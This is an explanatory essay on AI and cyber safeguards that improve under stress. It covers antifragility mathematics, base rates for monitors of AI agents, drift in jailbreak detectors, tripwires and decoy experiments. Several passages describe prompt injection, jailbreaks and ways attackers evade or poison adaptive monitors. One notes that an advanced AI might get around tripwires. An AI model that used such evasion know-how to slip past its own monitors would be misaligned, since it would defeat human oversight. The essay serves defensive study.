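# Safeguards that gain from stress: tripwires, honeypots, incident-triggered audits and red-team feedback in AI safety

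## Fragile, robust, resilient and antifragile safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system or its users. Engineers mostly judge safeguards by how well they keep working when something goes wrong. Some designs can also provide more information or protection as attacks and accidents accumulate.

A chatbot filter blocks any message that contains a phrase from a fixed list of known attacks. It stops nothing else, and after a thousand attacks the list is the same as before. A decoy file doesn't keep intruders out, but its owner learns something each time one opens it. The file sits among a company's real documents under an inviting name, and no employee has a reason to open it. When an intruder does, the company learns that someone is inside, when they opened the file and which account they used. If the next intruder takes another route, the company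 learns about that too.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C told developers to be wary of filters that block known phrases. In prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in material that an AI model reads, such as a hidden line in a job applicant's CV, and the model follows it. Attackers can phrase such a line in endless ways, so a list of known phrases always lags behind them.

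### Stress, and where it comes from

Stress is whatever strains a safeguard. It can increase in frequency, intensity, novelty or the skill of an adversary, and these increases do different damage. The phrase filter blocks a listed attack however often it is repeated, but it fails the first time an attack uses a phrase that isn't on the list.

It makes little sense to call a safeguard fragile or robust without saying to what. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), by the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady, treats fragility as a response to a given source of stress, such as knocks for a coffee cup or earthquakes for a house. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of power plants and other critical infrastructure, adds that the same configuration may gain from one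 kind of disturbance and break under another.

In AI, much of the stress now comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's mistakes are therefore actions and not just bad answers. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. They also apply stress on purpose, through evaluations and red teams. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A red team is a group of people or other models that attacks a system so that its developers can fix the weaknesses.

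### Four responses to stress

Harm to a fragile safeguard grows faster than the stress on it. Taleb and Douady's coffee cup survives years of small knocks and then breaks in one fall, so the single large shock does more harm than all the small ones together. The phrase filter is similarly fragile to novelty, because a slight change of wording makes it fail completely.

A robust safeguard keeps working under stress without improving. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) gives the example of a building that withstands earthquakes up to a particular magnitude, beyond which its performance falls off quickly. An AI example is a rule against prompt injection, relayed in David C's article: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An email assistant reading a stranger's message then has no access to sensitive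 tools, however cleverly the message is written. The rule holds where the filter fails, but repeated attacks don't improve it.

Researchers can define robustness exactly for a single model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls an image classifier locally robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image within a distance δ of *x*. The analyst must choose δ and the distance measure. Two photographs that look alike to a person may be far apart on that measure, and two that look different may be close, so a proof of local robustness covers only the kind of disturbance the analyst specified.

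A resilient safeguard returns to its earlier state after stress disturbs it. If a water company loses its billing system to ransomware, restores it from backups and leaves the same entry point open, Flowerday and colleagues would call it "resilient at best". Delseny and colleagues' white paper describes an AI counterpart, a monitor that checks a neural network while the network steers a machine. If the monitor detects an error, it switches control to a simpler controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees. This keeps the machine running, but the white paper listed the return to normal operation as an open problem. It also uses "resilience" more loosely, as a synonym for fault tolerance.

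Some protections work by being used up. Flowerday and colleagues mention the heat shield of a spacecraft, which burns away during re-entry, and explosive reactive armour, which detonates outward to protect a tank. Both save the larger asset, but neither gets stronger and both need replacing. Flowerday and colleagues also distinguish a "reliable" system, which performs well as long as conditions stay familiar. A filter that nobody has yet seriously attacked belongs in this category, whatever its record.

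Taleb calls something antifragile if it benefits from stress and variability within some range. Its response to stress is convex, meaning that the average response rises when the stress varies more around the same mean. The usual engineering example is Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately cause failures in a running service. The failures exposed hidden dependencies, and the engineers had to redesign around them. Flowerday and colleagues argue that injecting failures is only a means, since a company can do it for years while its systems stay merely robust. In their view, a system becomes antifragile only when the failures lead to a lasting improvement.

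Some processes in AI research come close to being antifragile. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, point to Adversarial NLI, a test of language understanding built in rounds, in which people wrote examples that the current model got wrong and those examples then helped train a better one. Jin and Lee also name Dynabench, a platform that keeps testing models on adversarial examples written by people, and red-teaming by AI companies. They regard all of these as partial cases, since adapting rapidly or patching repeatedly falls short of extending the range of conditions a system can safely handle.

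### From Taleb's book to AI

Taleb introduced the word in his 2012 book *Antifragile*, and the idea draws on options trading. The owner of a financial option gains when the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, because the possible gain is large and the loss is capped. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022), by Taleb and Jeffrey West, still explains antifragility through this sensitivity to volatility. Within a few years of the book, engineers were using the word for communication systems, infrastructure networks, aerospace and cloud computing.

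Mujumdar and colleagues at Ericsson's research laboratory in Bangalore made an early attempt to bring antifragility into AI. They worked on systems that reach goals by planning a sequence of actions, and they defined each term using plans. A plan is fragile if some hazard on its route can push the system into a state from which no plan leads to the goal. It is robust if its route avoids every state where a hazard can strike, and resilient if the system can still reach the goal from wherever the hazard leaves it. A system is antifragile if it starts out fragile to a set of hazards and eventually becomes robust or resilient to them.

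Their example was a wheeled robot on a grid of five by six cells. The robot could move and turn one cell at a time until an oil spill threw it off course. Its control software then switched on two finer movements, a small step and a small turn, which the robot used to work its way out. It could use them again at the next spill, and could even plan a more efficient route straight through one. The weakness of the example is that the designers had built in the finer movements from the start and hidden them from the planner, so the spill unlocked an ability rather than creating one. The paper acknowledges that a reader might call this artificial, but argues that planning with fewer actions is faster and needs fewer sensors. It measured no gain in performance and describes the work as preliminary.

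Delseny and colleagues were more sceptical in their white paper of March 2021. The contributors, specialists from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and other firms and institutes, wanted to know what would have to change before regulators could certify machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars. They used the same four terms, and they knew of no AI model at the time that was antifragile in Taleb's sense. They thought it debatable or incomplete to claim, as some people had, that the randomness in neural network training was an antifragile design. They did want more antifragile systems in the long run, though.

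That verdict reflects the white paper's date and its scope, which was limited to models that stop learning before deployment. Such a model cannot gain from anything that happens in use unless somebody retrains it or changes the system around it. Jin dropped the restriction in *Preparing for Black Swans* (2024), which framed antifragility through online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system keeps adjusting as new data arrive. In a 2025 position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jin and Lee applied the idea directly to AI safety, arguing that defences should improve over time as new threats appear.

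### Signal, protection and learning

"Benefits from stress" leaves open what the benefit is, and for safeguards it can be any of three quite different things.

One is signal, meaning more or clearer information. The decoy file gains only signal. Ordinary logs can gain it too, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack over several attempts, and more attempts leave a longer record. David C therefore recommends watching for an AI system's failed calls to its tools, which may reveal an attack in its early stages.

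Stress can make a system perform worse while producing information that might help improve it. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) tested five ways of organising language models to analyse banking risk, from a single model to teams of specialists, debates and ensembles. They wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten stressed versions of each, with contradictory claims, too much detail, ambiguous references or out-of-date figures. An automated judge scored the answers between 0 and 1. Average quality fell from 0.81–0.84 on the clean prompts to 0.54–0.57 on the stressed ones, a loss of about a third for every design, so none was robust, let alone improved by stress. They also used the scores to reconstruct how much stress each design had effectively undergone, and for all five this varied more widely than the stress they had applied. They interpret the extra variation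 as structure from which a later system could learn, but this remains a conjecture because they did not build that system. They call their result only "antifragility-compatible".

Protection is a different kind of gain, in which a safeguard tightens its limits as stress rises. A phone does this when it imposes a longer wait after each wrong passcode. For AI systems, Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alert when live data drift too far from the training data, and a designer could use such an alert to trigger the switch to the simpler controller. The limits relax when conditions improve, though, and the defence may be exactly the same in the next episode. A safeguard can therefore gain protection during an attack and still be only resilient over the year.

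Flowerday and colleagues count a change as learning only if the new system does measurably better than the old one against the same kind of stress, not just against the episode that prompted the change. Even the phrase filter learns in a sense if an analyst adds every successful attack to its list, but each addition blocks a wording that attackers have already used, and they have endless others.

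Current guidance on agents emphasizes learning from continuous testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that recommends red-teaming agents continuously, and a framework from IBM that turns this into "continuous red-team feedback loops". It also describes an open-source platform from the Chinese company Tencent that keeps scanning agents and their connections for security holes. Scanning leads to learning only when somebody repairs the holes it finds and repeats the attacks to check the repairs.

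Each gain has a drawback. Signal is useful only if people have time to read it, and some alarms will come from harmless activity. Tighter limits restrict legitimate users as well as attackers. People can learn from a failure only after it has happened, and Flowerday and colleagues insist that where lives depend on a system, human safety must come before any gain from disorder. Calling a safeguard antifragile is therefore not very informative without specifying whether it gains signal, tighter limits or lessons from failure, under what stress, and with what drawbacks.

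## How to tell whether a safeguard gains from stress

A safeguard's owner can count what it gains from stress, such as alerts read, attacks blocked or weaknesses repaired. The safeguard gains from stress if that count is higher under uneven stress than under steady stress with the same average. Taleb and his co-authors worked out the mathematics of this test for bank losses and drug doses. It also applies to safeguards, although a safeguard can pass the test and still be a bad one.

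### Losses beyond a breaking point

In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady start from the full range of possible outcomes, with losses on the left and gains on the right. They choose a centre, Ω, and a breaking point, K, to the left of it. They then measure the average shortfall below the centre, s:

s = ∫ (Ω − y) p(y) dy, over all outcomes y below Ω

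Here p(y) is the probability density of outcome y. The same integral taken only over outcomes below K gives ξ, the part of the shortfall that comes from disasters. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as s grows:

fragility at K = ∂ξ/∂s

Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve and that K lies two standard deviations below the centre. Outcomes below K then account for about 14% of the average shortfall, but for about 68% of the increase in that shortfall if the curve widens slightly. A small error in estimating the spread of outcomes therefore causes a much larger error in estimating the harm from disasters.

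The owner of a safeguard rarely knows the whole curve, but Taleb and Douady prove that the shape of the response to stress can be used instead. If the response is concave on the losing side, meaning that each extra unit of stress does more harm than the one before, the outcome is more fragile than the stress that drives it. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of the French bank Société Générale. In January 2008 the bank discovered a rogue trader's positions and sold roughly $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. The sale drove prices down, so the bank lost far more than it would have in ten sales of $7 billion spread over weeks or months.

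Taleb and Douady sort all payoffs into four types by their tails, the extreme losses on the left and the extreme gains on the right. An insurer has a fat left tail and a thin right one, since it can earn no more than its premiums and one hurricane can cost many times that. This payoff is fragile, and most safeguards look similar because nothing happens on most days but a single failure can be enormous. A payoff with two fat tails is fragile too. A company that invited attackers into its live systems might learn a great deal or lose everything, and the lessons would not make up for the loss. A payoff with two thin tails is robust. Only a payoff with a thin left tail and a fat right one is antifragile. A financial option is an example, since its owner can lose only the price paid for it but can gain much more.

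Taleb and Douady require two separate checks for antifragility, so it isn't simply fragility with the sign reversed. Fragility on the losing side must stay below a fixed bound, and gains on the winning side must respond to extra spread at least as strongly as they would if the response were linear. Showing that a safeguard is antifragile therefore takes more than one number, though a single bad one is enough to rule it out.

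In *Working With Convex Responses*, Taleb and West add that the property holds only over a specific range and for one random variable at a time. Their subject is cancer treatment, where a doctor might replace two equal doses with one of 120% and one of 80%. Whether the patient benefits depends on where the doses fall on the response curve. A smooth response that rises from a floor toward a ceiling has to be convex at first and concave near the ceiling. A detector that learns from attacks probably follows the same S-shape. It learns little from the first handful of examples, a lot from the next few hundred, and almost nothing from the ten-thousandth. It could therefore gain from variation early on and lose from it later.

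### A test with three numbers

Taleb and colleagues turned the idea into a test that needs only three evaluations:

H = [f(x − d) + f(x + d)]/2 − f(x)

Here x is the average stress, d is the size of the swing around it, and f is the payoff at a given level of stress. If H is positive, the response is convex over that range and swings help on average; if H is negative, they hurt, and if it is zero, they make no difference. When f measures harm rather than benefit, a positive H means swings hurt and a negative H means they help.

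The test was designed for bank stress tests, which usually report the loss from one bad scenario but not the loss if that scenario were slightly worse. Taleb and Douady give an example from public debt. A government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so a forecast that treats 9% as certain understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.

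Suppose a safeguard relies on a team of reviewers who can read at most five alerts a day. Alerts average five a day with a swing of five, so quiet days bring none and busy days bring ten. On a steady day the team reads all five alerts. On a quiet day it reads none, and on a busy day it reads five of the ten. The average over quiet and busy days is 2.5, so H = 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. Uneven arrivals halve the number of alerts the team reads, although the total number of alerts is the same.

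An analyst searching for a common cause can compare incidents in pairs. With n incidents, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which gives 0 for zero incidents, 10 for five and 45 for ten. The average of 0 and 45 is 22.5, so H = 22.5 − 10 = +12.5. The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of incidents, so a cluster of ten is more informative than two separate batches of five.

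Both results assume that nothing carries over from one day to the next. If the reviewers can leave unread alerts for the next day, they catch up on the quiet days and lose only time. If the analyst keeps records and compares incidents across days, ten incidents yield 45 pairs however they arrive, and clustering has no advantage. A pair is also only a chance to learn something. If the analyst can compare only incidents that the reviewers have read, ten incidents in a day give no more pairs than five do, because the reviewers stop at five. The average falls to 5 pairs, against 10 on a steady day, and H becomes −5, so one overloaded stage can turn a convex source of information into a concave one.

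A tripwire, a detector that raises an alarm or stops a process when something crosses a set boundary, can gain or lose from variation, depending on where the boundary is set. Suppose it sounds at eight failed logins an hour. Five failed logins every hour never set it off, but alternating between none and ten sets it off every other hour, so variation produces more alarms. If it sounds at three, five failed logins an hour set it off every time, and the same variation halves the alarms. Taleb and West describe the same effect for drugs, where variation helps to cross a threshold that lies above the average.

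The test can also miss a sudden collapse. Suppose a barrier holds completely up to a stress of 12 and then collapses, causing a loss of 100. With x = 5 and d = 5, all three values are zero and the barrier appears robust. With x = 8 and the same swing, the upper value is −100 and H is −50. For this reason, Taleb and Douady recommend repeating the calculation with progressively wider swings. They also defend the test's crudeness by comparing it to an inaccurate ruler, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. H can likewise reveal curvature even if the model behind f is wrong, provided the model's error doesn't itself change direction over the range tested.

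### Rising with stress, gaining from variability, improving afterwards

Taleb defines antifragility as gaining from variability, which depends on the curvature of a safeguard's response to stress. People who call a safeguard antifragile may instead mean that the response has a positive slope, so output rises with stress. A safeguard can have either property without the other.

Suppose a company faces ten equally common kinds of attack and learns about each kind the first time it meets one. On average, it will have met 4.1 kinds after five attacks and 6.5 after ten, so it learns more as the number of attacks rises. But if it has an even chance of facing zero or ten attacks, it can expect to meet only 3.3 kinds, fewer than if it were certain to face five. H is about −0.8, which means that the company learns less on average when the number of attacks is more variable.

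A safeguard's response can also be strongly convex even though every attack weakens it. If each attack destroys half of a safeguard's remaining capacity, then from a starting level of 100, five attacks leave about 3 and ten leave about 0.1. The average for zero and ten attacks is roughly 50, so H is about +47. The safeguard does better under uneven stress only because some periods have no attacks.

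Flowerday and colleagues guard against this with their requirement that the changed system outperform the old one under the same stress. They write U(θ, s) for the performance of a system in configuration θ under stress s, and Φ for whatever change its operators make afterwards. The system must show a positive "Jensen gain", which is the averaging test applied to the whole distribution of stress. It must also show a positive "post-disruption gain":

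G = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s)

In their invented example, performance starts as 1 − 0.3ε², where the stress ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The Jensen gain is −0.025. After a repair, performance becomes 1 + 0.2ε², the Jensen gain rises to 0.017 and G is 0.5ε², so both conditions hold.

Real data are harder to obtain. Flowerday and colleagues examined recordings from an industrial control test rig and found that the process deviated less from normal in later attacks than in earlier ones, with a rank correlation of −0.69, but they didn't count this as proof of improvement. They also noted that an operator usually has only one plant, and so can't run the old and new configurations side by side without a digital twin or a way to undo the change. This comparison is easier with software, because a developer can keep last month's filter and run it and the current one against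 the same attacks.

The choice of f can also determine whether the result is positive. De la Chica and colleagues applied the averaging formula to the spread of stress rather than the quality of the answers, so their result was positive even though quality fell.

Requiring both conditions seems too strict for most safety work. The company with ten kinds of attack fails the curvature test but still ends up better informed, and any defence with diminishing returns will eventually fail it. It usually matters more whether the new version beats the old one. Curvature is more useful as a warning, because a concave safeguard that passes a drill at average load will do worse in practice than the drill suggests.

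### Why alarms improve when attacks become common

The clearest case of a signal that rises with stress comes from a calculation about rare events. Suppose a monitor checks a million AI sessions and flags 99% of the bad ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positives).

If 10 of the million sessions are bad, the monitor catches nearly all of them and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alerts are real, so a reviewer has to read roughly 100 alerts to find one attack. If 1,000 sessions are bad, the same monitor catches 990 of them and flags 999 harmless ones, so about half its alerts are real.

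More attacks make the monitor's alerts more reliable, but they don't make the system safer. With 10 bad sessions, the monitor has about a 10% chance of missing one, but with 1,000 it misses 10. The share of alerts that are real rises with the number of attacks, but it is concave, so variability lowers its average. The share is 33% when there are always 500 bad sessions, but averages 25% when the number alternates between 0 (a 0% share) and 1,000 (50%).

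Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson thought intrusions might have to make up 30% of the activity to solve the problem, and by then the network would be in serious trouble anyway. In the calculation above, only one session in a thousand has to be bad for half the alerts to be real. Even so, nobody would choose to suffer more attacks to get better alarms, so his main point still holds.

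Detectors for AI agents are currently much less accurate than the monitor in the example. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that search an agent's tool calls for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than is likely in real use. The researchers then tested their own detectors at realistic attack rates. One caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Fewer than 8% of its alerts were real when attacks occurred in 2% of sessions, and 0.4% were real when attacks occurred in 0.1% of sessions.

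They also tried a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model and a 2% attack rate, about 32% of its alerts would be real on one benchmark and about 5% on another. For the first detector, the share of alerts that would be real ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

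*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for its own detector but warns against relying on it, because 87% of the test runs were failures. At realistic failure rates, most flags would be false. The paper recommends setting the alarm threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle, so the limit is again the reviewers who can read five alerts a day. Decoys avoid much of this problem because harmless users have little reason to touch them.

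### Frequency, intensity, novelty and skill

The calculation changed only the frequency of attacks, not their intensity, their novelty or the skill of the adversary.

Intensity matters most for barriers with a design limit, whereas detectors get worse as attacks become less familiar. Several teams have measured how quickly this happens. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated had a miss rate that rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Retraining a detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because jailbreaks in that period changed gradually. The method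 fails when an attack is wholly new, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on the mistake.

Malware detectors age in a similar way. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one trained on three months of files and tested on each later month. Malware families it had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of the month's total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of known families. The researchers had set its false-positive rate at 0.1%, but it reached 0.62% in one month. Retraining the detector monthly raised detection in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

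Defenders can also introduce novelty. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector knew from training, as if its owner had installed a new set, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%. Their detectors, when trained on one benchmark, did no better than chance on another.

Researchers rarely test the effect of attackers' skill. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt to the detector, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about their detector. The few available results are discouraging. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors caught 77% of attacks, but only 3% once the attacker manipulated a cue it relied on.

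The following table summarises how five common safeguards usually respond when one dimension of stress grows and the others stay the same.

| Safeguard | More frequent attacks | More intense attacks | More novel attacks | More skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | Unchanged | Unchanged until it runs out of capacity | Fails on whatever its rules don't cover | Fails more often |
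| Sealed sandbox | Unchanged | Holds up to its design limit, then fails | Holds unless the attack uses a route the designers overlooked | Holds until someone finds a flaw |
| Redundancy | Unchanged if failures are independent | Fails if one shock disables every copy | Fails where all copies share a blind spot | Fails if one attack works on every copy |
| Tripwire | More signal, up to the limit of its readers | Clearer signal once stress crosses the boundary | Signal only if the new attack crosses the boundary | Less signal from attackers who suspect it |
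| Learning defence | Improves, with diminishing returns | Improves only if it survives | Worse at first, better after an update | Improves only if updates keep pace with attackers |

None of the five gains in every column. The learning defence comes closest, and every one of its gains is conditional.

### Safeguards that only withstand stress

The fixed filter, the sealed sandbox and redundancy have no mechanism for gaining from stress, so any improvement has to come from the people who maintain them.

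Redundancy means having several copies or checks do the same job, so that one can fail without harm. If three independent monitors each miss 10% of attacks, all three miss the same attack 0.1% of the time. That rate stays the same however many attacks arrive, and it depends heavily on the monitors being independent. If all three run on the same language model and share a blind spot that covers 2% of attacks, they will together miss at least 2%, and a fourth copy won't bring the rate below that.

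Barriers with a fixed limit are also especially fragile to mistakes about how much the stress varies, as Taleb and Douady observe of buildings, bridges and nuclear plants made robust up to some level. If stress follows a bell curve, a barrier designed to withstand stress up to three standard deviations above the mean should fail about once in 740 trials. If the true standard deviation is 50% larger than the engineers estimated, the barrier will fail about once in 44 trials.

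Robustness can also conceal a decline. Flowerday and colleagues describe a plant that relies on manual overrides, temporary workarounds and exhausted staff to keep running after an attack. Its output looks steady, but its reserves are running down, so it is weaker when the next attack comes.

Antifragility requires a thin left tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare. A learning defence can't ensure this by itself, because it has to make mistakes before it improves. It needs barriers, backups and fixed limits to keep those early mistakes small. Jin and Lee, who want AI safety to become more antifragile, agree that redundancy and certified defences provide an essential safety net against known or bounded disturbances. They think this net makes it safe to explore more unusual ones.

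### Conditions for a real gain

In practice, a safeguard can gain from stress only if its owner can see that stress. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot conversations that the Chinese security company Sangfor retrains as new threats appear. Some of the threats it missed, such as requests for help with gambling, looked like ordinary traffic, and the team learned of them mainly from customer complaints. The team then added software that compares each conversation with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and groups the conversations that lie unusually far from theirs. Once a group contains at least 30 conversations, the software passes it to human analysts. This method will still miss a new kind of harm that appears in only a few conversations, however serious the harm is.

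The safeguard, or at least the part of the system that learns, also has to survive the stress. Taleb and Douady call natural selection antifragile because a volatile environment favours robust species, but it does so by eliminating the others. Likewise, a company may gain from an attack that defeats its filter, even though the filter does not, if the logs and the people who read them survive. The safeguard's owner should therefore decide in advance whether the safeguard itself or the company has to improve.

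The response also has to arrive in time. Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In its first two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. That is quick enough for a jailbreak that circulates for weeks, but against an agent that can do its damage in minutes, an update protects only the next target. A defence also can't start to adapt until someone knows that it failed, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists delayed feedback about whether an attack succeeded as one of the main obstacles to adaptive defences.

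Losses must also be bounded. Taleb and Douady's simplest example is a bet with a fixed stake, in which the gambler can't lose more than the stake, however extreme the outcome. Developers can limit their losses in a similar way by testing agents with fake money, releasing a model to a few users first or capping what an agent may spend. The lessons from each failure must then be worth more than the capped loss. If the harm is irreversible, there may be no later chance to use those lessons.

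Finally, the adversary must not control the signal. A safeguard that adjusts to what it observes will also adjust to what an attacker shows it, so an attacker could flood it with alarms or corrupt what it learns. Axelsson warned in 2000 that attackers could teach a self-learning detector to accept their activity as normal. The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested has no outside check on its labels, so it relies heavily on their assumption that attackers are unsuspecting. At Sangfor, by contrast, human analysts confirm that each new threat is real before the system starts to generate training data from it.

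## Tripwires and honeypots

Whoever sets a tripwire has to choose its threshold. A company worried about stolen accounts might set an alarm to go off whenever someone downloads 500 files in an hour. A patient thief will stay below that number, but if the company lowers it to 50, the alarm will also catch staff preparing for a business trip. Decoys largely avoid this choice because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one, so a single contact can be enough to set off the alarm.

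A honeypot is a decoy system or opportunity with no legitimate use, such as a server that looks like part of a company's payroll system but holds nothing real. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a false password, that raises an alarm when somebody uses or reads it. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), which added such traps to a network simulator, distinguishes honeypots, which are detailed and responsive enough to hold an intruder's attention for some time, from simple decoy machines, which do little more than appear on the network. A defender can deploy dozens of these simple decoys. Intruders usually assume simple decoys and honeytokens are real, even when there are signs that they aren't, because nearly everything else on a network is real.

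### Why decoys have few false positives

The Washington think tank FDD (2021) explains the advantage of a decoy account by comparing two accounts on a company's network. The first belongs to Smith, an authorised user. When the security team receives an alert about unusual activity on Smith's account, it may have dozens of other alerts that day, so it has to decide whether to investigate and then whether the activity amounts to a breach. The second account is in the name of Jones, who doesn't exist, so any activity on it indicates a breach and the team can respond immediately.

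An ordinary monitor classifies all activity, so any harmless session can trigger a false alarm. A decoy produces false alarms only when harmless people or programs touch it. If ten employees a year open a decoy file out of curiosity, its owner gets ten false alarms, whether the staff open a million real files that year or ten million. Decoys therefore avoid most of the rare-event problem that makes ordinary alerts so unreliable.

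A decoy file can still cause false alarms, because backup software may copy it or a new employee may click on it by accident. The owner can move it further from everyone's daily work, but then an intruder may not find it either.

Decoys are most useful against intruders who look like employees. *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026) notes that organisations struggle to detect people who log in with valid credentials and use the tools already on the network. Any of their actions could be part of somebody's job, unless it involves a decoy.

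An alarm from a decoy is much more informative than the absence of one. An intruder who goes straight to the real payroll server never touches the fake one, so an owner who sees no alarms can't tell whether anyone broke in.

### From computer networks to AI

By the early 2000s, security researchers were using honeypots to study real attackers. *A primer to deception technology*, from the security consultancy HALOCK, names the Honeynet Project as an early example. By the mid-2000s, companies were using networks of decoys to watch how intruders moved between machines. In the early 2010s, vendors began selling software that automatically planted fake credentials, machines and data.

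The US government's catalogue of security controls also has an entry for these traps. The entry's title changed from "Honeypots" to "Decoys" in the fifth revision, according to the copy in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*. Under the entry, organisations should isolate their decoys, because malicious code that an attacker releases in one could otherwise spread to the systems the decoy is supposed to protect.

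In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires for AI, mechanisms that would run diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. He thought they would be more useful during a system's development than against a mature superintelligence, which might find ways around them. At the time nobody had an AI agent on which to test the idea, and most evidence about decoys still comes from people breaking into computer networks.

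### Three attackers on a live network

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) reviews a series of experiments she ran as a US government researcher. In the first, a three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, while explaining their thinking aloud. The decoys were simple.

The first time, the attacking team did not know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network. The attackers targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, and they aimed 83% of their exploits, or attempts to break into a machine through a flaw, at decoys. When the exploits kept failing, they blamed their typing or their tools and did not suspect that the machines were fake.

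Before the second attack, the researchers told the attacking team that the network contained decoys. The team became more cautious and turned to machines that looked less vulnerable, but it was no better at telling decoys from real machines. This suggested that a warning alone might protect old machines that a company can't repair or remove.

The third time, the researchers repeated the warning but removed the decoys. The team spent a lot of time hunting for them, was very confident that some real machines were decoys, and never concluded that there were none.

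For the fourth attack, the researchers gave the attackers the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The attackers still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. They avoided detection, but only by using slower, older tactics. Ferguson-Walter counts the delay as a win for the defender, which is reasonable if the defender has another way to find the intruder in the meantime, since the decoys no longer provided any signal.

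The study had only three attackers and no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of each warning from what the team had learned on earlier visits. Ferguson-Walter and her collaborators designed a much larger experiment to address this.

### The Tularosa experiment

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study*, describe an exercise with more than 130 professional red-teamers. They had an average of eight years' experience in cybersecurity. The researchers varied two things independently, whether the network contained decoys and whether the attackers received a warning. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of them, who fell into four groups:

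| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 people | 28 people |
| Decoys | 30 people | 30 people |

Each person worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For two of the groups, the network also had 50 decoys. These gave almost the same responses to scans as real machines, but every exploit against them failed. The warning was a single sentence: "There may be deception on the network."

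Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. The two groups contained only about 60 people, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The result also depends on the number of decoys. An attacker who surveys a network where half the machines are fake will almost certainly encounter one early, and few companies have as many decoys as real machines.

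Ferguson-Walter also reports that 52% of the attackers' commands went to decoys. Since half of the machines were decoys, an attacker choosing at random would have sent them about the same share. The attackers evidently couldn't avoid the decoys, but unlike in the first study, there is no sign that the decoys attracted them.

The effects on the real machines are more impressive. With decoys present, the number of successes with the most popular exploit fell by 65% and the number of failures doubled. A standard intrusion detector watching the whole network raised 42% more alerts per person, but 44% fewer about real machines. The decoys thus made the attackers easier to notice and kept them busy away from the real machines.

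Some of that protection came from the network's larger size. The researchers added decoys without removing any real machines, so the attackers had twice as many targets and the same amount of time. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges this but points out that companies add decoys in the same way, so the extra work for the attacker is part of the benefit.

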